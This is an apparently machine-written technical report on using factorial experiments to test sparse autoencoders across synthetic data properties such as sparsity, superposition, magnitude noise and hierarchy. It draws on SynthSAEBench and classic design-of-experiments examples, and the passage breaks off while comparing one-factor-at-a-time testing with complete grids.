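# Factorial experiments for testing interpretability methods across data properties

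## Sparse autoencoders and the synthetic data used to test them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites the first network's internal state as a sum of a few learned directions. They hope that each direction stands for one concept. They often test SAEs on synthetic data generated from features they chose, so that they can compare what the SAE found with what they put in.

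The synthetic data used to test sparse autoencoders have several properties that an experimenter can adjust, including how many features are active at once, how much the features overlap, and whether some depend on others. Tests usually change one property and keep the rest at their defaults. A factorial experiment changes several together and runs the combinations, which shows whether the effect of one property depends on the setting of another. Statisticians in agriculture and industry worked out the theory in the twentieth century, along with smaller versions that run only some of the combinations.

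### Features and superposition

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. The list at one layer is an *activation*, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Interpreting each coordinate separately rarely works because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual alternative, the linear representation hypothesis, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, and an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. This report calls each of these directions a *feature*. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation, and it has known exceptions. For example, some models arrange the days of the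 week in a circle, which no single direction captures.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, some must overlap, and measurements of one feature pick up interference from others. This is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features in one dimension, where one feature adds 1 to a number and the other subtracts 1. Reading a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second works except when both fire, because they cancel to zero and both look absent. If each fires independently with probability $p$, this method recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. By this formula, overlap causes little loss when features are rare, with a share of 99% at $p = 0.01$ but only 57% at $p = 0.3$.

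### What an SAE computes

Older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they cannot list all the features of a model in superposition. An SAE can have more learned units, called *latents*, than the activation has dimensions. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, it takes an activation $a$ and computes

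$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It produces $f$, a list with one number per latent, most of them zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as $\hat{a}$ by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one learned direction per latent, each multiplied by its entry in $f$. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

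$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda S + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $S$ penalises the use of many latents, $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty, and the auxiliary term, which some types leave out, gives latents that have stopped firing a chance to recover. The average number of latents active per sample is the SAE's L0. The data have an L0 too, the average number of true features active per sample, and the two need not agree.

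SAE types differ mostly in how they keep $f$ sparse. The oldest type in common use, the standard L1 SAE, uses the sum of the latent activations as the penalty $S$. The number of active latents would be a more natural penalty, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it can't be minimized by gradient descent. Penalizing the sum also reduces the activations of latents that should be active. According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 type now serves mainly as a baseline.

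*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU sparse autoencoder, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is the number of active latents. This count has no usable gradient, so training estimates one from samples that fall close to the threshold.

BatchTopK SAEs, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), are trained without the penalty. For each batch of $n$ samples, they keep the $n \times k$ largest latent activations across the batch and set the rest to zero. L0 therefore averages $k$, but the number of active latents can vary between samples. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

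*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes the Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct the activation several times, using only its first few latents, then a longer run of them, and so on up to the full set. This favours common, general concepts in the early latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use runs of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents with BatchTopK selection.

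The Matching Pursuit type, from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), chooses latents one at a time, without a separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, for $k$ steps in total. Because each choice depends on the earlier ones, the procedure is more flexible than a single pass through an encoder.

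### Building one synthetic activation

Researchers have tested SAEs on synthetic data for years, mostly with small generators built for a single paper, some with fewer than ten features. SynthSAEBench is an attempt at a larger, shared generator. It first draws a random unit vector for each feature, then uses 100 optimisation steps to push these directions apart. The directions then stay fixed, and each sample goes through the same stages.

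The generator begins by deciding which features fire. For each feature $i$ it draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ and sets the firing indicator $z_i$ to 1 if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold,

$$\tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's firing probability and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. A feature with $p_i = 0.4$ has a threshold of about 0.25, and one with $p_i = 0.0005$ has a threshold of about 3.3. This looks like a roundabout way to toss 16,384 biased coins. The reason for it is correlation: if the $g_i$ come from a joint distribution in which some of them rise and fall together, the corresponding features tend to fire together, while each still fires as often as before.

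Every firing feature then receives a strength from a rectified Gaussian,

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

that is, a normal draw with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, with negative results set to zero.

The generator then applies the hierarchy, which consists of trees of features. A child keeps its strength only if its parent is active. If a parent's children are mutually exclusive and more than one is active, the generator keeps one at random and sets the others to zero. A final adjustment, on by default, multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's average, so that a strong "dog" feature goes with a strong "golden retriever" feature.

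The activation is the sum of what remains, plus a constant offset $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$.

Suppose that "animal" has an average strength of 5.0 and fires at 5.5 on one sample. Its children "dog" and "bird" have both passed their thresholds, with strengths of 4.6 and 4.9, and the random choice selects "dog". The strength of "dog" becomes $4.6 \times 5.5 / 5.0 = 5.06$. "Violin" has also passed its threshold, but its parent "instrument" has not, so "violin" drops to zero. The activation contains 5.5 times the "animal" direction, 5.06 times the "dog" direction and whatever else fired. The SAE receives only the resulting 768 numbers, while the experimenter keeps the list of features that fired and their strengths.

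Gating and exclusion would make children fire much less often than their stated probabilities, so the generator raises those probabilities beforehand. It divides a child's probability by its parent's, then multiplies by one plus the expected number of competing siblings. For example, if a parent fires on 20% of samples and each of its four children should fire on 2%, the paper's formulas give each child a sampling probability of 13%. Gating and exclusion then reduce that to about 2.1% if the siblings fire independently. The correction is approximate, and the experimenter can switch it off.

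### The default configuration and its adjustable properties

The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees of 85 features each, with four children per node down to a depth of three. The other 5,504 are outside any tree (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). Firing probabilities follow a Zipfian curve, the kind that describes word frequencies, from 0.4 for the most common feature down to 0.0005. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on these data, because SAEs for real models also have fewer latents than the models have features. A training run of 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU.

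The experimenter can change all of this. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* documentation includes the code that builds the default, with a named setting for each property below.

| Property | Quantity that describes it | What the experimenter sets | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sparsity | Data L0 | Firing probabilities | About 34 |
| Superposition | Mean maximum cosine | Number of dimensions; number of features | About 0.15 |
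| Magnitude noise | Standard deviation of a feature's strength | Distribution of the $\sigma_i$ | Typically 0.5 to 0.6, against means of 4 to 5 |
| Hierarchy | Number, branching and depth of trees; share of exclusive siblings | The same | 128 trees, 4 children per node, depth 3, all siblings exclusive |
| Correlation | Rank and scale of the correlation matrix | The same | Rank 25, scale 0.1 |

The data's L0 is the sum of the rates at which the features actually fire, so halving every rate halves L0. The default L0 is 34, or about 25 if one counts only the 4,096 most frequent features, which are the ones an SAE of the recommended width could at best learn.

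For superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take each feature, find the other feature whose direction lies closest to it, and average the cosines of those closest pairs:

$$\rho_{\text{mm}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} \lvert d_i^\top d_j \rvert.$$

A mean maximum cosine of zero means that all $N$ directions are perpendicular. For random directions in $D$ dimensions, the paper gives the approximation $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$. The formula has the right form but gives 0.11 rather than 0.15 at the default setting, so it is better for comparing settings than for computing a level. It shows that the mean maximum cosine depends strongly on the number of dimensions and only weakly on the number of features. Scaling the default value of 0.15 with the formula gives roughly 0.26 at 256 dimensions and 0.11 at 1,536, the two ends of the paper's range.

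Magnitude noise differs between features by default because the generator draws each $\sigma_i$ at random, but an experimenter can give all features the same value. The generator correlates features through the normal numbers $g_i$. At rank 25 and scale 0.1, the paper's formula implies a weak correlation between two features' numbers, typically about 0.05 in either direction. Hierarchy creates a far stronger dependence because a child never fires without its parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call hierarchy a more extreme form of correlation.

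Other researchers have begun to use these settings. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the same generator with the scaling of children by their parents turned off, and varies the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536.

### Measuring reconstruction and recovery

Three scores matter most in what follows. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

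$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(a)}.$$

It is 1 when the SAE returns every activation exactly, and it makes no use of the true features.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which SynthSAEBench adopts from *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), measures how closely the directions of an SAE's latents match those of the true features. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize total similarity, and the MCC is the average absolute cosine over the pairs. An SAE with 4,096 latents is scored on only 4,096 pairs, so it can score a perfect 1 even when there are more true features than latents. An SAE with random directions would still score above zero, because at the default settings a random direction has a cosine of around 0.15 with its nearest feature.

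F1 compares firings. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature that its direction matches best. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was really active, recall $R$ is the share of the feature's firings that the latent caught, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

An SAE can score well on explained variance and MCC but poorly on F1, as an example with two features shows. A parent feature fires with strength 3 along one axis, and a child feature fires with strength 4 along a perpendicular axis on nine out of ten of the parent's firings. The activations are then (3, 0) when the parent fires alone and (3, 4) when both fire. Suppose the SAE's first latent points along the parent's axis and fires only when the child is absent, while its second latent points along (0.6, 0.8) and fires with strength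 5 when both are present. Reconstruction is exact, so explained variance is 1. But the first latent, which should detect the parent, misses 90% of the parent's firings, so its F1 is 0.18. The MCC is still 0.9, the mean of the first latent's cosine of 1 with the parent and the second latent's cosine of 0.8 with the child.

This solution has a lower loss than the correct one. On the joint firings, a correct SAE would use two latents, with an L1 penalty proportional to 3 + 4 = 7, while the faulty one uses a single latent, with a penalty proportional to 5. Researchers call this fault *feature absorption* and have found it in SAEs trained on real language models. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with "s" that does not fire on "short" because a latent specific to "short" fires instead.

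SAEs can recover feature directions much less accurately than in this small case. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and SAEs of 3,200 latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any learned direction. On SynthSAEBench-16k, with the SAE's L0 at 25, Decode Research lists Matching Pursuit with the highest explained variance of the five SAE types (0.84) but the lowest F1 (0.45). Matryoshka explains less of the variance (0.78) but has an F1 of 0.88. Ranking these two by reconstruction alone would put Matching Pursuit first, although Matryoshka detects the features better.

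### Why real language models offer no ground truth

Computing MCC requires the true directions $d_i$, and computing F1 requires a record of which features fired. Nobody has either for a trained language model, because its developers chose a training procedure and never specified the features. Researchers train the SAE to find those features, but good reconstruction does not show that it has found them, as the examples above show. The answer may not even be unique. Barez and colleagues note that when feature directions overlap strongly, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation.

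Researchers therefore use proxies, such as whether a few latents are enough to identify a text's language, and the reliability of these proxies is itself a research topic. Song and colleagues suggest computing the MCC between two SAEs from separate training runs, reasoning that SAEs which recover the true features should agree with each other. In their synthetic tests, this agreement tracked true recovery. On a real model, it remains indirect evidence because both SAEs can have the same error. Absorption is a likely shared error because the loss rewards it.

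Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound. Its features are linear directions by construction, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a real model, where the features may be less tidy. That argument holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other respects, and they say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlation, the hierarchy or the superposition to match a real model. They estimate that the default overlap between features resembles that of a billion features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and calculate that it is considerably more than trillions of features would produce at the width of a modern large model. The default is therefore one plausible combination of settings among many, perhaps a harsh one, and a ranking of SAE types obtained there may not hold at the others.

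## What an interaction is and why these data properties should interact

A score obtained at the default settings carries over to other settings only if each property of the data has about the same effect at every level of the others. Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The smallest experiment that can reveal an interaction has two factors at two levels each, which makes four cells.

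### Two factors at two levels

Call the factors A and B, and write $y_{+-}$ for the response with A at its upper level and B at its lower one. Factor A then has two effects, $y_{+-} - y_{--}$ when B is low and $y_{++} - y_{-+}$ when B is high. The main effect of A is the average of the two, and the interaction is half the difference between them:

$$\text{ME}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{++} - y_{-+}) + (y_{+-} - y_{--})\right]$$

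$$\text{INT}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{++} - y_{-+}) - (y_{+-} - y_{--})\right]$$

The textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* uses these definitions. Exchanging A and B does not change the interaction, so each pair of factors has only one.

The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example from spring manufacturing. The response is the percentage of acceptable springs at two oven temperatures and two quench temperatures, and each figure is the average of two runs.

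| | Cooler oven | Hotter oven | Effect of oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quench temperature | 64 | 77 | +13 |
| Higher quench temperature | 55.5 | 88.5 | +33 |
| Effect of quench | −8.5 | +11.5 | |

The main effect is (13 + 33)/2 = 23 points for the oven and (−8.5 + 11.5)/2 = 1.5 points for the quench, and the interaction is (33 − 13)/2 = 10 points. NIST's glossary uses a different convention, halving each effect again so that it equals a coefficient in the fitted equation, which makes the oven's effect 11.5. A higher quench temperature lowers the result by 8.5 points with the cooler oven and increases it by 11.5 with the hotter one. Under either convention, someone who looked only at main effects would miss this and probably drop quench temperature from further work.

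The same interaction can change the size of one factor's effect and the sign of the other's. The hotter oven always helps, by an amount that depends on the quench temperature, but the effect of the quench temperature changes sign depending on the oven temperature. R Documentation's *Glossary for DoE terminology as used in RcmdrPlugin.DoE* gives a similar example from crash tests, in which enlarging an airbag reduces chest acceleration if the bag inflates fast and increases it if the bag inflates slowly.

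Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction *quantitative* if it only changes the size of an effect and *qualitative* if it reverses the direction. They write that qualitative interactions are relatively rare but usually of considerable interest. Their example is the risk of endometrial cancer among users of one type of hormone replacement therapy. Among women with a body mass index below 25, users had 1.54 times the risk of non-users. Among women with an index of 30 or more, users had 0.67 times the risk. A single average would make it look as if the therapy makes little difference, which is true of neither group. In tests of SAEs, an interaction is qualitative if changing a data property changes which SAE type scores best.

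The word "interaction" means only that the effects are not additive, and the mechanism still has to be found.

### An error that needed two causes

Interpretability research has a good example in Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal trained a small network that squeezes a list of feature strengths $x$ into 20 numbers and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

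Column $W_i$ is the direction that the network has given to feature $i$. In SynthSAEBench the experimenter fixes the directions, but here the network learns them, and the experiment measures how much they overlap. For each feature, Bal computed

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

$D_i$ is 1 for a feature whose direction has unit length and is perpendicular to all the others. It is one half for each of two unit-length features that point in opposite directions and are perpendicular to all the rest. Bal counted a feature as dedicated if $D_i$ was above 0.9 and as superposed if it was between 0.1 and 0.9.

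The experiment included a control with 20 features in 20 dimensions. Every feature can have its own dimension, so the correct share of superposed features is zero. Bal's sparsity $s$ is the probability that a feature is absent from a sample, so $s = 0.99$ corresponds to a data L0 of 0.2. After 1,500 training steps, 82% of the features came out as superposed at $s = 0.99$, and about 8% at $s = 0.95$. Bal reran the suspicious cells with 8,000 steps, and the superposition disappeared.

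| Features classed as superposed | 8,000 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low sparsity | 0% (inferred) | 0% |
| Sparsity 0.99 | 0% | 82% |

Bal reported no problem at the lower sparsities, so the table shows zero for them. The top left cell is an inference, because Bal reran only the cells that looked wrong. The inference is safe because if 1,500 training steps were enough, 8,000 should be too.

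Starting from that cell, neither raising sparsity alone nor shortening training alone changes the result. The error appears only when both change. By the formulas above, the main effect of sparsity, the main effect of short training and the interaction are each 41 points. But every step between neighbouring cells changes the result by either 0 or 82 points, so the averages don't describe any single step.

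Bal's first sweep used 1,500 training steps throughout. With that many steps, raising sparsity produces the full 82 points, which would naturally have suggested that sparse data cause superposition even when there is room for every feature. Bal caught the error because the right answer was known. When there are more features than dimensions, researchers expect superposition, so they would have mistaken the same effect of under-training for a real result.

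Bal explains that a rare feature appears in few training batches, so the network seldom gets a signal to adjust that feature's direction. On this account, the result should depend on how many times a feature has appeared, which is proportional to the number of steps multiplied by $1 - s$. That product is 15 for the run with 82% superposed features (1,500 × 0.01), 75 for the run with 8% (1,500 × 0.05), and 80 for the long run with none (8,000 × 0.01). These three points fit the explanation well, though they can't establish a law. Two factors that affect an outcome through their product will generally interact on the original scale.

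In *Do Interactions Matter?*, the statistician George Box (1989) used a table of the same shape to argue that such cases are important. Some engineers had been hearing that interactions did not matter, or that a change of scale would remove them. Box answered with an experiment in rabbit breeding. A hutch that is empty or holds only a doe or only a buck produces no young, but a hutch with both produces eight. The two main effects and the interaction are all 4, although no hutch produced four young.

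Box's industrial example came from the bearing manufacturer SKF, where Christer Hellstrand had tested three factors in eight runs. The design of the cage that holds the balls made little difference. Changing the heat treatment of the inner ring and the osculation of the outer ring (how closely its groove fits the balls) together made the bearings last five times as long. Manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades, and Box thought they had probably missed the improvement because most engineers changed one factor at a time, which is a plausible explanation. These cases show that an interaction can matter a great deal, but Box chose them for their effect, so they are little evidence of how often interactions matter.

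Berrington de González and Cox point out that the pattern with one odd cell is in a way simpler than the absence of interaction. It takes two numbers to describe, the common value and the value of the exceptional cell, while a table with separate additive effects for both factors takes three. They therefore recommend testing the data against each pattern. Reporting two main effects and an interaction for Bal's table would be correct, but "only sparse data with short training fail" is shorter and more informative.

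### Interaction is not correlation between factors

An interaction between factors is a property of the response, while a correlation between them depends only on which combinations of levels the experimenter ran. The R glossary gives the example of comparing large tyres made of one material with small tyres made of another. Because size and material always change together, the experiment cannot show which of them caused a difference, or whether they interact. The remedy is to *cross* the factors, so that every level of one occurs with every level of the other.

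Bal's corrected data have this problem on a small scale. The under-training was corrected by giving more steps only to the affected cells, so high sparsity now coincides with longer training. This does no harm in the control, because the right answer is known and every cell reaches it. Elsewhere, a difference between sparse and dense cells could in principle be partly due to training length.

The correlation setting in SynthSAEBench is a third thing again, a property of the data that an experimenter can vary like any other factor.

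### Sparsity crossed with the number of features

Bal also tested every combination of seven sparsities and three feature counts (40, 80 and 160) in 20 dimensions. The table shows the average share of dedicated features over three training runs with different random seeds. Where no standard deviation is shown, it is zero to two decimals.

| Sparsity $s$ | 2 features per dimension | 4 per dimension | 8 per dimension |
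|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Raising sparsity from 0 to 0.30 lowers the dedicated share by 0.74 with two features per dimension and does not change it with four. The interaction is half the difference between these effects, (0 − (−0.74))/2 = +0.37. Random variation between seeds is at most 0.01 in these four cells, far too small to account for the interaction.

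This number depends heavily on the levels. With sparsities of 0.30 and 0.80 instead, the share falls by 0.26 in the first column and by 1.00 in the second, and the interaction is −0.37. With 0 and 0.80, the interaction is exactly zero, because both columns start at 1 and end at 0. The columns differ only in the sparsity at which the share drops, and an experiment with two widely spaced levels would miss that difference, so abrupt drops like these need more levels. An interaction is therefore specific to the levels tested, and a report that omits them is incomplete.

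The numbers in Bal's table mostly contradict its caption, which states that more features per dimension require less sparsity before superposition dominates. At a sparsity of 0.30, most features are already superposed when there are two per dimension, but none are when there are four or eight. The small difference between 0.51 and 0.47 agrees with the caption but is within the variation between seeds. Bal's text correctly describes the transition as later at four and eight features per dimension, so the caption is probably a slip.

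The value of 1.00 in the top row probably includes features that the network dropped, because 40 features cannot each have their own dimension in a space of 20. When the network drops a feature, its column shrinks almost to zero, but $D_i$ can still equal 1 because its numerator and denominator shrink together. Bal describes this weakness elsewhere in the paper, but checked column length only when $D_i$ was below 0.1, so dropped features were probably counted as dedicated. The interaction still holds if the response is read as the share of features that are *not* superposed.

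In the grid cell with eight features per dimension and $s = 0.99$, no feature counts as dedicated or superposed, since $D_i$ is about 0.08 for all 160. Bal calls this a third regime, "diffuse sharing", in which each feature overlaps slightly with many others. The cutoff may be why this looks like another effect that requires two extremes at once, because dividing a smoothly changing quantity into classes can produce an abrupt interaction. The average squared length of the columns in that cell is 1.40. If 160 directions with that squared length spread out as evenly as 20 dimensions allow, each has $D_i = 20/(160 \times 1.40) \approx 0.09$, just under Bal's cutoff of 0.1. With four features per dimension and the same squared length, $D_i$ would be about 0.18 and the features would count as superposed.

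### Why superposition and sparsity should interact

Bal's network learned its own directions. In data for testing SAEs the directions are given, and there a short calculation predicts how the properties combine. Suppose one tries to read the strength of feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto its direction. Leaving out the constant offset, the result is

$$d_i^\top a = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j \, (d_i^\top d_j).$$

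The first term is the signal, and the second is interference from every other feature that is active on the same sample and not perpendicular to feature $i$.

Its typical size follows in three steps. For random directions, the cosine $d_i^\top d_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so interference averages zero. The squared cosine has an average of $1/D$ in $D$ dimensions, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note. And because the signs are independent, products of different terms cancel on average and only the squares remain. Each active feature thus contributes $\mathbb{E}[c^2]/D$ to the variance, where $\mathbb{E}[c^2]$ is the average squared strength of a firing feature. Multiplying by the data's L0 gives

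$$\text{Var(interference)} \approx \frac{L_0 \cdot \mathbb{E}[c^2]}{D}.$$

SynthSAEBench pushes its directions apart before use, so they are not quite random, but this can reduce the variance by at most 5%. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a lower limit for the overlap of $N$ directions in $D$ dimensions, whose square is $(N - D)/(D(N-1))$. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the squared limit is 0.00124, compared with 0.00130 for random directions.

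At the benchmark's defaults, the data's L0 is 34 and the average strengths run from 5.0 down to 4.0. Taking 4.5 as typical and adding the variance from magnitude noise gives $\mathbb{E}[c^2] \approx 20.25 + 0.5$. The variance of the interference is $34 \times 20.75 / 768 \approx 0.92$, so its standard deviation is about 0.95, compared with a signal of 4.5. The standard deviation rises to about 1.65 in 256 dimensions, the narrowest setting that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, and falls to 0.68 in 1,536 dimensions.

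These figures are calculated from the published settings, and they can be checked against measured activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that activations have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so the average squared length is about 809. Dividing by 768 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.03, slightly more than 0.95. The most frequent features are probably also the strongest, which would explain the difference.

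We should expect the data's L0 and the dimension to interact because they enter this formula as a quotient. Doubling L0 from its default adds 0.92 to the variance in 768 dimensions and 2.76 in 256. Similarly, reducing the dimension increases the variance more when more features are active.

A real encoder can do better than a plain projection. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression, a simple supervised classifier, to detect each of the 4,096 most frequent features from the activations, and it reached an average F1 of 0.974. The kind of decoder also changes how much sparsity helps. In the two-feature example from Shi and colleagues, lowering the firing probability from 0.3 to 0.01 raises the share of variance that the nonlinear reading recovers by 42 points, while the best linear reading recovers half at either rate. The algebra alone therefore gives an interaction of 21 points.

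Liu and colleagues observed a related interaction in trained networks. They used a model much like Bal's, with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. They made the frequency of the feature with rank $i$ proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, so frequency falls more steeply when $\alpha$ is larger. They varied the degree of superposition separately, using a training setting, so they could cross it with $\alpha$. They then measured how quickly the network's error fell as they added dimensions, and summarised this as an exponent.

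With weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, and its error comes from those it ignores. In the cases closest to no superposition, the exponent was about $\alpha - 1$, so it followed the frequencies directly. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and its error comes from their overlap. The exponent then stayed near 1 over a wide range of $\alpha$ and rose only when the frequencies fell very steeply. Studying feature frequency in only one of these regimes would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. These results concern the network's own error rather than an SAE's score, so they make interactions in SAE tests more plausible but don't demonstrate them.

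### Magnitude noise and hierarchy

Magnitude noise enters the formula through $\mathbb{E}[c^2]$, where at the default it contributes only 0.5 out of 20.75. It is likely to affect the signal more, because noisy features sometimes fire weakly, and a weak firing is hard to tell from interference. Suppose that features have an average strength of 4.5 and that a firing is lost when its strength is below one standard deviation of the interference. If the standard deviation of the strength is 0.5, practically no firings are lost in either 768 or 256 dimensions. If it is 2, about 4% are lost in 768 dimensions and 9% in 256. The criterion is crude, but the pattern does not depend much on it. Reducing the number of dimensions causes this kind of loss only when some firings are weak.

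Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that more magnitude noise raised MCC and lowered F1 for every SAE type they tested. They suggest that occasional strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak firings become hard to separate from superposition noise. The second half of this explanation implies an interaction, because magnitude noise should then lower F1 much less when the space has many dimensions than when it has few. Their results cannot test this because they varied magnitude noise and the number of dimensions in separate experiments, each time keeping the other at its default.

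Hierarchy does not appear in the variance formula because, with random directions, the products of different terms cancel even if the features always fire together. Hierarchy instead changes the incentive for absorption, which is the reduction in L1 penalty each time a parent and its child fire together. The average reduction per sample is proportional to how often they do, so halving all the firing rates while keeping the child equally likely given its parent would halve it. This makes an interaction between hierarchy and data sparsity likely, but we can't work out by arithmetic how much of the incentive turns into actual absorption during training.

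### Interactions that depend on the scale

Some of these interactions disappear if one measures the response differently. The table gives the predicted variance of the interference at two levels each of the data's L0 and the number of dimensions.

| Data L0 | 768 dimensions | 256 dimensions | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 0.92 | 3 |
| 34 | 0.92 | 2.76 | 1.84 | 3 |

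The differences are unequal, and the interaction is 0.46. The ratios are equal, and taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences:

$$\log \text{Var} = \log L_0 + \log \mathbb{E}[c^2] - \log D.$$

On this scale, each factor adds its own amount, so the interaction is zero. Both descriptions are correct. The engineers' claim that interactions can be transformed away, which Box disputed, is true of this interaction.

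The choice of scale can even change the sign of an interaction. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a lung cancer study in which, compared with exposure to neither tobacco nor asbestos, smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. If the extra risks added up, the combined figure would be 30.9, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale, though not statistically significant. If the risks multiplied, the figure would be about 221, so the interaction is strongly negative on the multiplicative scale. Which scale to use depends on the purpose. The study was meant to inform policy, and for that the absolute number of extra cancers matters. Berrington de González and Cox also warn against choosing a scale only because it removes the interaction, if nobody can interpret the result.

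A reversal of sign survives every such change of scale. Any sensible transformation preserves order, so if A+ scores higher than A− at one level of B and lower at the other, it will also do so on the log scale and every other order-preserving scale. An interaction also survives when A has an effect at one level of B and none at the other, because equal values stay equal and unequal values stay unequal. No such transformation can therefore remove the interaction from Box's rabbits or from Bal's four cells.

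Scores such as MCC and F1 have no obvious natural scale. Both have a maximum of 1, so an SAE that already scores 0.97 can gain little from easier data, and this alone can produce an interaction with the difficulty of the data. For explained variance, the logarithm of the unexplained share is a reasonable alternative, because equal steps on it correspond to equal percentage reductions in error.

The variance formula also allows a direct test of whether interference alone determines how these two factors affect an SAE's F1. If it does, F1 should depend on the data's L0 and the number of dimensions only through their ratio. Data with an L0 of 34 in 768 dimensions would then give the same F1 as data with an L0 of 17 in 384 dimensions, and some transformation of F1 would remove the interaction between the two factors. The scores may well differ, though, because halving every firing rate also halves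 the number of times each feature appears in training, and in Bal's control that alone was enough to produce a false result.

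## One factor at a time compared with a complete grid

That comparison needs a cell in which the data's L0 and the number of dimensions both differ from their defaults. Published tests of SAEs rarely include one, because they usually change one property at a time and return it to its default before changing the next. A *full factorial* design, or complete grid, runs every combination of the chosen levels. With two levels per factor, each added factor doubles the number of cells, so five factors need 32 cells and ten need 1,024. Changing one factor at a time needs only 6 cells for five factors and 11 for ten.

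Varying one factor at a time takes fewer runs than a complete grid, and experimenters long considered it more scientific too. Fisher (1926), a statistician at the English agricultural research station Rothamsted, rejected that view in *The arrangement of field experiments*. The usual advice for field trials was to ask Nature one question at a time. Fisher called this "wholly mistaken" and wrote that Nature, when asked a single question, "will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed". For example, a fertiliser may pay with one variety of a crop but not with another, in which case a question about the fertiliser alone has no single answer.

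Modern critics correctly argue that changing one factor at a time cannot estimate interactions, needs more runs for the same precision, and leaves most of the possible combinations untested. These three problems matter to very different degrees in tests of SAEs.

### Predicting a cell that nobody ran

With two factors at two levels, changing one factor at a time fills three of the four cells. The formula for the interaction needs all four. Anything the experimenter says about the missing cell rests on the assumption that the two effects add up:

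$$\hat{y}_{++} = y_{+-} + y_{-+} - y_{--}.$$

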